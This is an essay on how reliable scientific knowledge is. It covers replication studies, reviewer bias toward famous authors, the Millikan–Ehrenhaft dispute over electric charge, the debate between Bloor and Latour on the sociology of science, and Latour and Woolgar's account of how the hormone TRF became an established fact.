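The robustness figures provide context for the immigration study. When other analysts disagreed with a published finding, they usually failed to find the effect and almost never found its opposite. Results in economics are similar. Douglas Campbell, Abel Brodeur and colleagues tried reasonable alternative analyses on 17 papers from a leading journal, as summarised in Marginal Revolution's *The robustness reproducibility of the American Economic Review* (2025). On average, 51 per cent of the alternatives gave a significant result, with a range from none to 93 per cent for individual papers.

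Effects shrink in replications so regularly that noise alone can't explain it. A preference for positive results would be enough, even if everyone were honest. Suppose the true correlation between two things is 0.10, and researchers study them in samples of 100 people. At that sample size, a correlation is significant only if it reaches about 0.20. Roughly one study in six will reach that by luck, and each will show an effect at least about twice the true size. If journals publish only those studies, every published correlation will be too large until someone repeats the work with several thousand people and finds 0.10.

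The preference for significant results is a social cause that distorts the content of the literature. SCORE's researchers examined 3,066 claims from 200 papers and estimated that 90 per cent of them reported significant results. *The multiplicity of analysis strategies jeopardizes replicability* describes analysing small data sets in many ways until something striking turns up as "a highly profitable strategy". This kind of interest is an odd one for the strong programme, though, because the phrenologists of Edinburgh supposedly wanted a particular doctrine about the mind, whereas a psychologist who needs a publication often hardly cares which result they get.

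A failed replication does not prove the original study wrong. Tyner and colleagues give the example of a 2009 study that used President Obama to provoke a political reaction. Anyone repeating it today has to decide whether to use Obama or the current president, and the answer depends on a theory of why the first study worked. If the replication fails, the two sides can argue about that theory, much as Weber and his critics argued about pulses. The success rate also depends on the criterion for success, and the thirteen criteria that Tyner and colleagues tried gave figures from 29 to 75 per cent.

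### Famous names

The "Matthew effect" is Robert Merton's name for the tendency of eminent scientists to get more credit than unknown ones for similar work. In *Nobel and novice*, Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) tested it with a real manuscript by Vernon Smith, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2002, and his former student Sabiou Inoua. Smith had more than 54,000 citations at the time and Inoua had 42, according to *Reviewers award higher marks when a paper’s author is famous*. Huber's team invited about 3,300 researchers to review the paper for a finance journal. Some saw only Smith's name, some only Inoua's and some no name.

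More people agreed to review the paper when they saw Smith's name. Of the reviewers who saw his name, 23 per cent recommended rejection, compared with 48 per cent of those who saw no name and 65 per cent of those who saw Inoua's. Everyone was judging the same paper, so the names must have made the difference. The effect is large, and the reviewers broke Merton's norm that scientists should judge a claim without regard to who makes it.

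Reviewers could argue that a good track record is evidence of careful work, and some of Weber's colleagues treated it that way. That argument is stronger for a result nobody can check than for a manuscript the reviewer can read. The reviewers' judgments were also noisy, since those who saw no name split almost evenly over whether to reject the same manuscript. Huber's team used one paper in one field and measured recommendations, not what anyone came to believe about financial markets. Reputation can still have a lasting effect on what a field believes if the papers it keeps out of print are better than the ones it lets in.

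In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin studied how the presence of eminent scientists affects a field. The title refers to the physicist Max Planck's remark that new truths win when their opponents die. The study compared the research areas of 452 leading life scientists who had died while still active with similar areas whose stars had lived. After a death, the star's collaborators published less in the area, while outsiders published about 8 per cent more. The outsiders also drew on different earlier work and produced an unusually large share of highly cited papers.

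Few of the stars were journal editors or sat on grant committees when they died, so few could have blocked rivals directly. Outsiders seem mostly to have stayed away by choice. They also entered less often in fields where the star's surviving collaborators held such positions.

Azoulay and his colleagues measured who works on a problem and with what ideas, but not whether the star had been wrong, so their result supports Planck only in part. Deterring rivals can still protect an error, because if they avoid a subject for twenty years, nobody runs the experiment that would have shown its leading figure to be wrong. The 8 per cent increase suggests that such deterrence is real but modest, at least in biomedicine, where a newcomer can usually find another laboratory and other funding.

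### Does this carry over to physics?

Most of these figures come from psychology, economics and the study of politics, but biomedicine looks no better where anyone has checked. A project on laboratory studies of cancer finished in 2021 after repeating 50 experiments from 23 papers, and the median effect was 85 per cent smaller than the original. Expensive instruments still leave room for judgement. *The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes* cites a test in which 70 teams analysed the same set of brain scans. No two teams prepared the images in the same way, and the differences affected their conclusions.

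Nobody has repeated a large random sample of physics papers, so there is no comparable figure for physics, but there are reasons to expect a better one. Analysts' choices matter most when the effect is about as small as the differences between reasonable analyses, as it was with the red cards. The mercury in Boyle's barometer fell by most of the height of the column, and no sensible choice of analysis would have made that disappear. Physicists can also often strengthen a signal or reduce the noise in their instruments, while sociologists can't increase immigration to make its effects easier to measure. And the threshold for announcing a new particle is far stricter than one chance in twenty, which keeps most chance results from being published as discoveries.

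In 2018 the collaboration behind the Event Horizon Telescope, a network of radio dishes around the world, ran a small test of the many-teams kind. Its data on the black hole in the galaxy M87 could be turned into a picture in several ways, and it split its members into four teams that were not allowed to compare notes. All four produced a ring of about the same size. A group outside the collaboration later got a different picture from the same data, but new observations with an additional telescope showed the ring again. The new observations are more convincing than the agreement among the four teams, whose members shared much of their training.

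Physics has some of the same faults as the other fields. In 1986, Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff examined old measurements of the speed of light and other physical constants and found that experimenters had regularly overstated their precision. Experts still disagree about faint signals, such as LIGO's borderline candidates. It seems reasonable to expect physics at its edge to resemble social science, and physics with strong signals and many independent measurements to differ from it considerably. That would fit the limits Franklin put on the experimenters' regress.

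### Who finds the errors?

The errors in these studies lasted for years. SCORE's researchers began in 2019 with papers from as early as 2009, and about half of the studies they could repeat did not replicate. Reviewers and editors had approved all of them, which counts against the view that scientific institutions filter out mistakes on their own.

But psychologists themselves exposed the problems in psychology, and economists retested other economists' findings. In the immigration study, the organisers reran every team's code, found mistakes in some of it, and told the teams, several of which then changed their results. Scientists also seem to know more about which findings are weak than readers can learn from the journals. Before SCORE's replications, two groups of researchers forecast which findings would replicate, one through structured discussion and the other through a betting market.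 Their best forecasts were right 76 and 78 per cent of the time, when about half of the papers replicated. The economists whom Campbell and Brodeur surveyed overestimated how robust the papers in their leading journal were, but they could still tell which ones were more robust.

This is a problem for the view that a community's judgement is only its own convention. The forecasters could not know how new volunteers would behave in the repeated experiments, yet they were right about three times in four. A sociologist could answer that forecasters and replicators share the same training, and so agree on what a good experiment looks like. Shared training may well explain why both groups distrust the same designs, but it doesn't explain why the volunteers usually behave as the forecasters expect.

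Finding errors still takes money and access to other people's data. SCORE's researchers looked for the data behind 600 papers and could get them for only 24 per cent. When the authors had shared both data and code, the team got at least roughly the published numbers for 91 per cent of the papers it re-ran. When the team had to rebuild the data from public sources, the figure was 38 per cent.

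## Does reality still help to explain what scientists believe?

Many of the findings that SCORE's researchers retested failed to replicate because new volunteers did not behave as the original papers had reported. So what scientists believe depends partly on how the world is. David Bloor accepts this, but he argues that the world often cannot explain why two scientists disagree. His example, from a 1999 article, is the dispute between Robert Millikan and Felix Ehrenhaft over whether electric charges smaller than the electron's exist.

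### Two physicists and one electron

The historian Gerald Holton shows in *The scientific imagination* (1998) that Ehrenhaft, later Millikan's opponent, was at first just as committed as Millikan to the idea that matter and electricity come in smallest units. In the spring of 1909 Ehrenhaft measured the charge on tiny fragments of metal from a silver arc and got a figure about 4 per cent below today's. Millikan was still working with whole clouds of water droplets. When he connected a 10,000-volt battery to hold a cloud still, the electric field swept the cloud away but left a few droplets hanging in the air, because the pull on their charge happened to balance their weight. He started timing single droplets and got a figure about 3 per cent below today's.

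In February 1910 Millikan averaged the measurements he trusted most and left out Ehrenhaft's. Ehrenhaft had timed some particles as they fell and others as an electric field moved them sideways, so his result was an average, not the charge on any one particle. Millikan gained nothing by the omission, since Ehrenhaft's figure was close to his own, but Holton thinks Ehrenhaft took it as a challenge. Ehrenhaft and his students worked on the question for years and reported charges well below Millikan's unit. Each man recalculated the other's results, but they still disagreed.

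Bloor assumes, as most people do, that Millikan was basically right, and so that electrons helped to cause Millikan's belief in them. But electrons also acted on Ehrenhaft's particles, and Ehrenhaft did not come to believe in them. Bloor wants to know why the two men differed. Because the electron is common to both, he concludes, in a remark Kochan quotes, that it "drops out of the story". Similarly, a fire inspector who explains why one house burned down and the house next door didn't will not mention oxygen, although neither could have burned without it. Bruno Latour took Bloor to mean that the electron makes no difference at all, but Bloor meant only that it doesn't explain the difference between the two men.

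Philosophers call this kind of explanation contrastive, because it answers "why this rather than that?". Salkım (2018), in *Contrastive Evaluation of Explanations in Studies of Scientific Knowledge*, retells an example from the philosopher Alan Garfinkel. A priest asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, and Sutton replied that banks were where the money was. His answer explains why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the priest wanted to know why he robbed anything.

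The electron becomes relevant again when we ask why different methods agreed, because the explanation needs something they had in common. By early 1910, Ehrenhaft's metal fragments, Millikan's droplets, Ernest Rutherford's work on radioactivity and Max Planck's theory of radiation had all given values for the unit of charge within about 2 per cent of one another. Rutherford had already argued at a meeting in Winnipeg in August 1909 that it was no longer reasonable to expect such agreement "if the atoms and their charges had no real existence". Sociologists who study disputes will seldom need the electron in their explanations, partly because they have chosen cases where scientists disagreed.

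### Bigfoot in the cave

The two sides of a dispute have not always had the same contact with reality, so reality can sometimes help explain why they disagree. In an example that Kusch reports, Tim Lewens imagines that Bigfoot is hiding in a cave. Jim goes in and sees the creature, while John stays outside and sleeps. Jim now believes that Bigfoot is in the cave and John doesn't, and nobody can explain the difference without mentioning Bigfoot. Lewens thinks scientific communities often disagree because one has encountered a part of the world that the other has not.

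*Are There Really Electrons?* (Franklin, 1997) describes a real case of this kind. In the late nineteenth century, Heinrich Hertz passed cathode rays, the glowing beams in a vacuum tube, between two electrified plates. The rays did not bend, and he concluded that they had little or no electrical character. J. J. Thomson got the same result at first, but the rays bent when he repeated the experiment with less gas in the tube. The leftover gas had been conducting electricity, which prevented the bending. Thomson later identified the rays as streams of particles, which physicists now call electrons. A historian has to mention the gas to explain why he and Hertz disagreed.

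Bloor and his colleague Barry Barnes wrote in 1982 that sociologists must allow for "any differential exposure to reality". Lewens calls this a concession. Kusch thinks that is unkind, since Barnes and Bloor had made it part of their position long before Lewens objected. On his reading, Bloor never meant to exclude the electron from every explanation.

### Can facts explain only true beliefs?

The philosopher Nick Tosh argues in *Science, truth and history, Part I* (2006) that a fact can help to cause someone's belief in it, as water in a cellar can make the owner believe that the cellar is wet. A false belief cannot be caused this way, because there is no such fact. Thomson believed that the ratio of the electron's charge to its mass was about 10¹¹ coulombs per kilogram, and his belief is hard to explain without the true ratio, 1.76 × 10¹¹. Tosh concludes that anyone who admits that scientists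 know things has to explain some true beliefs in a way that cannot explain false ones. If so, the symmetry principle, which requires the same types of cause for true and false beliefs, is false.

Ian Hacking argued that truth never explains belief. A list of the reasons why a cosmologist came to believe in the Big Bang, he said, will not include the fact that it happened. Tosh answers that Hacking confuses justification with explanation. The cosmologist cannot offer the theory's truth as a reason for believing it, but the Big Bang may still have caused the radiation that convinced her.

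That answer seems right, but it damages symmetry less than Tosh supposes, because facts help to explain false beliefs too. Hertz was wrong about cathode rays because of the gas in his apparatus, and Thomson was right partly because he had removed enough of it from his. Both beliefs had physical as well as human causes, though only Thomson's matched one of its causes. Whether this counts as symmetry depends on what Bloor means by the same "type" of cause, and Salkım complains that Bloor never gave a test for this. If "physical conditions in the apparatus" is one type, the two cases satisfy the principle. If a type has to be as specific as "the fact that the person believes in", no historian could satisfy the principle, and it would not be worth defending.

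Tosh's argument about Millikan is harder to answer. He thinks differences between the two men's experiments explain why only Millikan came to believe in the electron. But a difference in apparatus explains this only if electrons exist and carry the charge Millikan said they did. Otherwise there would be no reason for one apparatus to produce whole-number multiples of a single number.

Kochan defends Bloor with a distinction between a topic and a resource. A historian who asks how people came to believe in electrons has made that belief the topic, and should not also use it as a resource to explain itself. When Bloor mentions electrons, Kochan takes him to mean only whatever natural causes produced both men's data. He applies the same rule to the cave, so a historian may not cite Bigfoot to explain why Jim believed in Bigfoot. In *Contrastive Explanation and the 'Strong Programme' in the Sociology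 of Scientific Knowledge* he adds that it is realists who restrict historians unacceptably, by committing them in advance to one account of what was there.

This rule makes sense as a precaution, because a historian who already knows the answer may stop looking for other causes. But the creature still has a role in the explanation. A historian who avoids the word "Bigfoot" still has to say that something was in the cave and that only Jim was in a position to see it. Sociologists also suspend belief in just one claim at a time. Kusch observes that when they study how Millikan's claims became credible, they talk freely about atoms, electric currents and gravitation.

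Harry Collins has another objection to citing reality to explain only one side of a dispute. *Symmetry, Forced Asymmetry, Direct Apprehension and Elective Modernism* (Collins, 2014) argues that this makes sense only if that side apprehends the truth directly. If everyone relies on interpretation, interpretation explains both sides. He thinks almost nothing in modern science is open to direct apprehension, since even specialists depend on instruments, earlier results and colleagues. He is right about that, but requiring direct apprehension is too strict. A person who reads a thermometer also relies on its makers, and the temperature of the room is still part of the reason she believes it is 20 degrees.

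Collins allows that one-sided explanations might be tolerable once almost all scientists agree, though he doubts that anyone would learn much from them. The year before LIGO recorded its first signal, he suggested that gravitational-wave astronomy might reach that point in thirty or forty years.

### The same evidence, read differently

Kusch changes the Bigfoot story to show when Bloor's argument does work. Suppose around 1900 Jim and John both searched the region where Bigfoot was supposed to live, and neither saw it. Jim found some droppings and thought Bigfoot had left them. John examined the same droppings and explained them differently. Even if Bigfoot did leave them, that does not explain why only Jim thought so, because both men were looking at the same thing. The explanation must come from what each man brought to the evidence, such as background beliefs and training.

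The contrast argument works when two people interpret the same evidence differently, but it fails when they have had different contact with the world. Kusch puts Millikan and Ehrenhaft in the first group, because they shared their data and recalculated each other's results. Holton's account of their laboratories suggests that this was true only some of the time. Millikan timed drops of liquid, which are round and have a known density, whereas Ehrenhaft timed fragments of metal, whose shape and density he had to assume. The electron and the differences between these particles both help to explain why Millikan's results fell into neat steps and Ehrenhaft's did not. The electron doesn't help to explain their later disagreement, when both men had the same published tables and interpreted the numbers differently.

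Social causes had already affected what each man saw. Millikan adopted the study of charged clouds from British and American physicists. Ehrenhaft came from a Continental tradition of watching fine particles jostle under a microscope, so he had metal dust available. Each man's training influenced which objects he measured, and those objects influenced what he found. A historian therefore needs both the social and the physical explanation.

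Millikan and Ehrenhaft also did not share all the evidence, because Millikan did not publish everything. One of his drops gave a value for the electron's charge that was 40 per cent too low. He wrote "won't work" in his notebook and left it out. Franklin suspects that he wanted to avoid giving Ehrenhaft evidence to use against him. In a 1996 book that Salkım summarises, Barnes, Bloor and John Henry argue that Ehrenhaft might have stayed in the debate longer if Millikan had published all his observations. If they are right, the outcome depended partly on a social cause, but that cause worked by keeping evidence from a rival, so the two men again differed in the evidence they were exposed to.

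### Reasons that nobody can state

Millikan was more open in his 1910 paper on water droplets. He marked his observations with up to three stars for quality and gave the better series more weight in the average, but he stated no rule for turning stars into weights. He also admitted to discarding seven observations. Three of these agreed with the rest to within 2 per cent, but he considered them so uncertain that he would have discarded them if they had disagreed, so he felt obliged to discard them anyway. Holton concludes that Millikan thought he could recognize a good run even when he could not express its quality in numbers.

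Kusch sets out David Papineau's argument that whether this should worry anyone depends on what justifies a belief. On what Papineau calls the Cartesian view, a belief is justified only if it rests on good reasons that the believer can consciously produce. He thinks people who hold this view end up defining truth as whatever good reasoning leads to, and good reasoning as the way scientists think. If sociologists then find rivalry or politics in the thinking of successful scientists, Cartesians have to conclude that science is discredited, because they have no independent idea of truth.

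Papineau prefers reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that is usually right, even one the believer does not understand. Most people can recognise a friend's voice on the telephone without being able to say how, and they are still justified in believing that the friend is calling. Reliabilists start with truth and judge methods by how often they reach it, so social causes discredit a belief only if they make the method unreliable. A physicist's wish to beat his rival might make his work worse if it tempts him to hide results, but it might improve his work if it makes him check them.

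Reliabilism turns the question about Millikan's judgement into one that evidence can settle. Franklin reports that if Millikan had used all his good oil-drop data and done every calculation as he said he had, his final value for the electron's charge would have changed by only one part in a thousand. That clears Millikan of distorting the value, but it does not settle whether smaller charges exist, because a single genuine drop with 60 per cent of the electron's charge would have refuted him while hardly changing an average over many drops.

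Physicists later reanalysed the "won't work" drop and found that its data were indeed unreliable. *The Search for Fractional Charge Elementary Particles and Very Massive Particles* describes a modern version of Millikan's experiment, in which physicists measured tens of millions of drops from 17 milligrams of silicone oil and found no evidence of fractional charges. *Search for Free Fractional Electric Charge Elementary Particles* reports that one drop did not fit, with 0.294 of an electron's charge. The experimenters published this result and gave upper limits on how common such charges could be, so others can judge whether they were right to set the drop aside.

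Papineau's argument leaves open whether science is reliable. Reliabilists still have to find out how reliable a given method is, and in Millikan's case other physicists did much of that work.

### Ten barns and a façade

Kusch agrees with Papineau that the case studies do not automatically discredit science, but he disputes a further step that Lewens takes. Bloor wrote that nobody can prove absolutely that one scientific theory is superior to another, and that there are "only locally credible reasons". Lewens replied that one method may simply be more reliable than another, whether or not anyone can prove it to an opponent. Kusch uses an example about barns to argue that reliability is not a natural fact of this sort.

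Jones sees what looks like a barn from a distance and believes that it is one, but it is a façade, a false front with nothing behind it. The county where he lives has ten barns and one façade, so if he formed a belief about each of them he would be right ten times out of eleven, or 91 per cent of the time. But the county belongs to a province with ten barns and ninety façades, where he would be right only 10 per cent of the time. In the state as a whole, the proportions are reversed again. Whether Jones's method is reliable therefore depends on which group of cases somebody counts, which philosophers call the reference class. Kusch concludes that reliability "needs a human calibration".

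Each of these percentages is a fact, though, and would be the same even if nobody had worked it out. People choose which one to use, and some choices are better than others. If Jones never leaves the county, the province's façades are irrelevant to how often he will go wrong. Some comparisons between methods also hold in every class, and Lewens needs facts of this kind. For example, a person who walks round the back of each building will do better than Jones in the county, the province and the state.

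Other comparisons do reverse. Someone who called every building a façade would be right 9 per cent of the time in the county, much less often than Jones, and 90 per cent of the time in the province, much more often than he would be. In such cases nobody can say which method is more reliable without choosing a class, so Kusch's point holds. That point matters most when the class consists of scientific theories and the question is how often successful theories are true.

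### Success and abandoned theories

Realists usually answer this question with the no-miracles argument, also called the argument from success, which Hilary Putnam and others made popular in the 1970s. Niels Bohr's theory of the atom shows the argument's appeal. In 1913 Bohr supposed that the electron in a hydrogen atom circles the nucleus only in certain orbits. From the electron's charge and mass and one other constant, he calculated the number that determines the colours of light hydrogen gives off. With Millikan's improved measurements, the calculation agreed with the observed number to about 0.1 per cent.

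Within about a decade physicists had abandoned Bohr's orbits. Critics of realism have many similar examples. In 1981 Larry Laudan listed about a dozen once-successful theories that scientists now consider false, including the caloric theory of heat and the theory that light travels through an invisible medium called the ether. At the Winnipeg meeting where Rutherford defended atoms, Thomson said the ether was "as essential to us as the air we breathe". The critics argue that if past theories could succeed without being true, present ones may too, and that scientists will probably come to reject today's theories as well. Philosophers call this argument the pessimistic induction.

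Kusch finds that Bloor, who might seem likely to use this argument, instead draws what he calls an "optimistic induction." Historians have always found competitors to past theories, so competitors to today's theories will probably turn up too. Sociologists can therefore study any theory as one choice among several. The induction leaves open whether the theory is false.

The pessimistic induction depends on the choice of reference class, just as the barn example does. Someone who bets that a theory is false will win often if the theories are all those that scientists have ever accepted. She will win less often if they are only those that have made precise predictions of new facts, though critics and realists disagree about how much less. Even a poor record for past theories would not show that nobody has good evidence for anything. John Norton argues in *Realism* that antirealists inflate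 the fact that evidence can mislead into general scepticism, while ambitious realists play that fact down.

Franklin replies that Schrödinger's equation, which replaced Bohr's theory in 1926, also assumes an electron with the same charge and mass and predicts the same colours for hydrogen. Later theories changed the account of the electron several more times, but its charge and mass stayed the same apart from improvements in measurement. This suggests that Bohr's success came from the parts of his theory that physicists kept. Bloor objects that a successful prediction belongs to the whole theory, so nobody can credit it to one term. That is a fair warning about any single theory, but when several theories with little else in common make the same prediction, the part they share is the obvious place to look for the reason.

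It is easier to tell afterwards which parts of a theory are right. Millikan took the success of Bohr's calculation as proof that "the equation of an orbit means an actual orbit", and he challenged critics to find another explanation. He admitted that Einstein's equation seemed completely successful, yet he refused to believe in Einstein's particles of light. Physicists now think he was wrong about both the orbits and the particles.

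One way to do better without hindsight is to ask whether unrelated methods give the same answer. By 1910 they had done so for the unit of charge, whereas the case for circular orbits rested mainly on the light from hydrogen and similar atoms. *Understanding the success of science* offers another way.

This 2022 paper focuses on control, meaning an experimenter's ability to create and manipulate a phenomenon. Millikan could change the charge on a drop by bringing radium or X-rays near it, whereas nobody at the time could manipulate an orbit in a comparable way. He and his colleagues watched between one and two thousand such changes in charge, and he reported that every one was a small whole multiple of the same unit.

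The ether is a harder case. In the 1860s James Clerk Maxwell calculated the speed of electromagnetic waves from measurements of electricity and magnetism, and the result was close to the measured speed of light. He concluded from this agreement between two unrelated methods that light was a wave in the same medium that carried electric and magnetic forces. Realists usually reply that the agreement supported the speed and the equations, which physicists kept, but not the medium. In 1905 Einstein kept the equations and dropped the ether, using evidence that Thomson also had, yet in 1909 Thomson still thought the ether essential. Neither man could have settled the matter from the success of Maxwell's theory alone.

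## Are scientific facts made or discovered?

When Thomson called the ether essential in 1909, most physicists would have agreed with him, but a generation later most thought it had never existed. Realists say that physicists corrected a mistake. The French philosopher Bruno Latour and the British sociologist Steve Woolgar argued instead that scientists make facts, and sometimes unmake them, and that a finished fact looks like a discovery only because people have forgotten the work that went into it.

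Latour began to develop this idea in the Ivory Coast, where white teachers told him that boys at the technical schools could not "see in three dimensions". He found that the schools taught engineering drawing to boys who had never handled an engine. He began to doubt the distinction between scientific and prescientific minds, and decided to study scientists as anthropologists had studied farmers. In October 1975 he joined a hormone laboratory at the Salk Institute in California for two years, though he spoke poor English and knew nothing about science. *Laboratory Life* (Latour and Woolgar, 1979) presents much of what he saw from the viewpoint of a puzzled fictional observer.

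### Turning rats into paper

The laboratory's head, Roger Guillemin, studied the substances the brain uses to control the pituitary gland. The observer was struck by how much everyone wrote. Technicians wrote numbers on tubes, in ledgers and on the fur of rats. They treated samples from the rats for a week and put the samples into a counter, which printed a sheet of figures. Then they threw away the tubes, which had cost several hundred dollars, and kept the sheet. A computer turned the figures into another sheet, a technician drew a curve from that, and the curve went into a paper.

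Latour and Woolgar use the term "inscription device" for any equipment that turns a substance into a usable figure or diagram. Once scientists have the diagram, they discuss it as if it showed the substance directly, and they stop mentioning the rats and tubes used to produce it.

The sentences in the papers interested Latour and Woolgar even more. They sorted them into five types according to how much doubt or history each one carried. Their main case was TRF, or thyrotropin releasing factor, a hormone from the brain that makes the pituitary stimulate the thyroid gland. It is a peptide, a short chain of the amino acids that make up proteins. The scale could apply to TRF like this:

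| Type | Kind of statement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Conjecture | "TRF may turn out to be a peptide." |
| 2 | Claim that draws attention to the evidence | "There is some evidence that TRF contains three amino acids." |
| 3 | Claim credited to somebody | "Guillemin and Schally have established that TRF is Pyro-Glu-His-Pro-NH₂." |
| 4 | Plain assertion, as in a textbook | "TRF is Pyro-Glu-His-Pro-NH₂." |
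| 5 | Taken for granted | Nobody states it. A researcher orders TRF from a chemical company and uses it to study something else. |

Much of the laboratory's talk consisted of attempts to move statements along this scale. In one exchange, a colleague objected that a scientist might simply be measuring melatonin, another hormone known to have the same effect. The scientist answered that he did not believe the melatonin data. Each had taken something the other assumed and turned it back into a claim. Latour and Woolgar admit that the scale is rough, since a reference can weaken a statement by reminding readers that somebody had to establish it, or strengthen it by supporting it.

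### The making of TRF

In 1962 many physiologists believed in a substance like TRF, but nobody knew what it was made of. A Japanese group had published a list of its amino acids that proved to be wrong. In 1963 Guillemin set out fourteen conditions that any new substance of this kind had to meet before he would accept it. Meeting them took so much money and equipment that competitors in Japan, Czechoslovakia and England gave up. That left Guillemin with one serious rival, Andrew Schally, and both laboratories processed enormous quantities of brain tissue from slaughterhouses.

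By 1969 chemists had established that TRF contained three amino acids, which can be arranged in six orders. Schally had already made all six chains, found that none had any effect and concluded that TRF was not a peptide. Roger Burgus, Guillemin's chemist, also found no effect but suspected that one end of the chain needed changing. He altered that end of all six, and one became active. A further change at the other end brought it even closer to the natural hormone.

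Even so, Burgus and his colleagues wrote in July 1969 that natural TRF was not this compound, because the traces of the two differed slightly. Schally's group soon announced that it was. That September Burgus managed to get natural TRF into a mass spectrometer, an instrument that identifies a molecule from the masses of its fragments. Nobody in the field could see a significant difference between the results for natural TRF and the synthetic compound. Researchers stopped writing that TRF was "like" the compound and wrote that it *was* the compound. Laboratories that had taken no part in the search began to buy it.

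According to Latour and Woolgar, scientists had only statements while they were still arguing about TRF. Once the argument stopped, they seemed to have both a statement and an object that it described. Although the statement had come first, they then treated the object as the reason for it, and people said that TRF had been there all along. Latour and Woolgar conclude that the "out-there-ness" of a fact is "the consequence of scientific work rather than its cause".

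They insist that they are not denying the existence of facts or of reality, and they call their refusal to use reality to explain agreement "a methodological precaution". As a rule for historians, this is close to Kochan's advice not to use a belief to explain itself. But they also write that the statement and the object match because "they are the same thing", which is a claim about the object. Readers therefore disagree about Latour's position. Kuukkanen, a philosopher who has examined Latour's early work, takes him to deny only that people have independent access to reality. The philosopher James Robert Brown, in *Latour's Prosaic Science*, takes him to hold that people make the facts, and complains about how much use anti-realists get out of the Latin root of the word "fact", which means "to make".

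One of Latour and Woolgar's arguments for the bolder claim is that a realist who tries to describe the real TRF can only repeat the formula. But every description is limited in this way, and it does not follow that a mountain is made of words because a person can describe it only in words.

Latour and Woolgar also argue from cases in which scientists stopped accepting something as a fact. On a Tuesday, the scientists thought a peak on a chart showed a real substance. On Wednesday they blamed an unreliable instrument, and on Thursday a new batch of extract convinced them again that the substance was real. Latour and Woolgar describe this as the construction and deconstruction of reality. But on Wednesday the scientists thought they had been wrong the day before, not that the substance had existed and then vanished. The rest of their behaviour makes little sense unless there was something they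 could be wrong about.

Later research on TRF also counts against the bolder claim. Latour and Woolgar noted that TRF might still prove to be an artefact, since nobody had yet measured it convincingly in the body. In the 1980s molecular biologists found the gene from which rats make it. The gene encodes five copies of a short sequence that cells convert into exactly the compound Burgus had identified. The biologists knew what they were looking for, but they could not have put it in the gene. A defender can say that they had merely extended the network of laboratories in which TRF exists. They did extend it, but that does not explain why their result agreed with Burgus's.

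### Latour against Bloor

At first Latour and Woolgar presented their book as support for Bloor's strong programme. By the second edition, in 1986, they had dropped the word "social" from its subtitle because, they said, it meant nothing once everything was social. Latour had come to think that Bloor stopped halfway, and in 1992, as Kochan recounts, he called for "one more turn after the social turn". Sociologists had refused to cite nature as the reason a dispute ended, because scientists agree about what nature is like only once the dispute is over. Latour argued that the same was true of society, so sociologists should not cite society as the reason either.

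Latour instead offered an account with many kinds of actor. The best-known example is his colleague Michel Callon's study of French biologists who tried to restock a bay with scallops. They needed the fishermen to leave the young scallops alone and the scallop larvae to attach themselves to collecting bags. The larvae attached at first but later mostly did not, and the fishermen raided the stock. Callon described the larvae and the fishermen in the same terms, as parties whose cooperation the biologists failed to keep. *An Adept and Amusing Analysis of Science*, a review in The Scientist of Latour's 1987 book *Science in Action*, sums up the resulting picture of science as a loose network of alliances that connects laboratories to consumers and politicians.

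Latour's main charge was that Bloor had copied Immanuel Kant, who held that people know things only as they appear to human minds, and never the "thing-in-itself". According to Latour, Bloor had replaced the mind with society and given nature no role in shaping knowledge. Bloor replied in a 1999 article, "Anti-Latour", that nature plays a large role. He argued that an animal learns about its surroundings because they act on it, so the distinction between a knower and the thing known is a biological fact that doesn't depend on Kant's philosophy.

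Latour's reply, *For Bloor and Beyond*, acknowledges a debt to Bloor but rejects as impossible his definition of the social world. In it, Latour also misreads Bloor's remark about Millikan, Ehrenhaft and the electron, and Bloor retorted that Latour had "confused different 'differences'". Latour would have done better to point out that Millikan and Ehrenhaft had measured different kinds of particle, which would not have required him to give up the idea of an independent nature.

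Kochan sides with Bloor and argues that Latour changed the subject from how people construct knowledge about nature to how they construct nature. He thinks Latour also assumed that we can know only what we have helped to make. Latour's treatment of objects as actors makes this hard to believe. If the scallops helped to determine how the project ended, they must have been able to attach or not before anyone knew which they would do. An object that exists only as the result of a settlement cannot have helped to bring it about. Latour could say that the scallops changed along with the dispute, as biologists' descriptions of them certainly did.

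### Could Ramses II have died of tuberculosis?

Latour tested his view on the case of the pharaoh Ramses II, whose mummy went to Paris for treatment in 1976. By Latour's account, specialists there found that the king had died of tuberculosis around 1213 BC. In a 1998 magazine article, Latour asked how a pharaoh could have died of a bacterium that the German doctor Robert Koch identified only in 1882, and compared the diagnosis to saying that machine-gun fire had killed him. The diagnosis needed X-rays, a hospital and trained doctors, which Paris had in 1976 and ancient Egypt did not. Latour later suggested that the events of a past year can change, so that since 1976 the events of 1213 BC have included a death from tuberculosis.

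The comparison with a gun fails because bacteria, unlike guns, don't have to be manufactured. Ramses could have caught tuberculosis long before anyone had the equipment to diagnose it. In 1997 a team led by the pathologist Andreas Nerlich reported finding DNA of the tuberculosis bacterium in the lung of another Egyptian mummy. The diagnosis of Ramses could be wrong, since diagnoses made from mummies can be mistaken, but whether it is wrong depends on what happened in his body.

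Boghossian raises three objections to the general claim that people construct all facts. First, many facts are older than people, so people cannot have caused them. Second, it is part of the concept of an electron that electrons do not depend on us, so nobody who understands the word can think that we can create them. Third, if one community can construct a fact, another might construct its opposite, and both would then have to hold. An example nearly arose in the summer of 1969, when one laboratory wrote that TRF was not a certain compound and another wrote that it was.

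Kukla (2000), in *Social Constructivism and the Philosophy of Science*, calls the usual philosophical objections "drastically inconclusive", although he rejects, for other reasons, the view that all facts are constructed, and develops new objections of his own. A determined constructivist could resist the usual objections by pointing out that people can make some facts about the past. For example, when a court annuls a marriage, it becomes true that the couple were never legally married, even in the years when everyone thought they were. A constructivist can answer the objection about opposite facts by saying that neither laboratory had a fact until the dispute ended, or that each fact holds only for the community that made it, which leads to relativism.

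These answers show that the view is not absurd, but they give no reason to believe it. A court can undo a marriage because being married is a legal status, but it cannot undo an infection, which consists of bacteria multiplying in someone's tissue.

In *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995), the philosopher John Searle gave a formula for facts of the first kind: X counts as Y in context C. A piece of printed paper counts as a dollar in the United States because people accept it as one, and if they all stopped for good it would be only paper. People can count paper as money and money as a fine, but the chain has to start with something, such as the paper, that exists whether or not anybody counts it as anything. TRF has facts of both kinds. Other scientists cited the two laboratories about equally, partly because they did not want to take sides, so the laboratories came to share credit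 for the discovery, which infuriated the researchers in both. Their colleagues' opinion settled who got the credit, but it could not have settled how many amino acids the molecule has.

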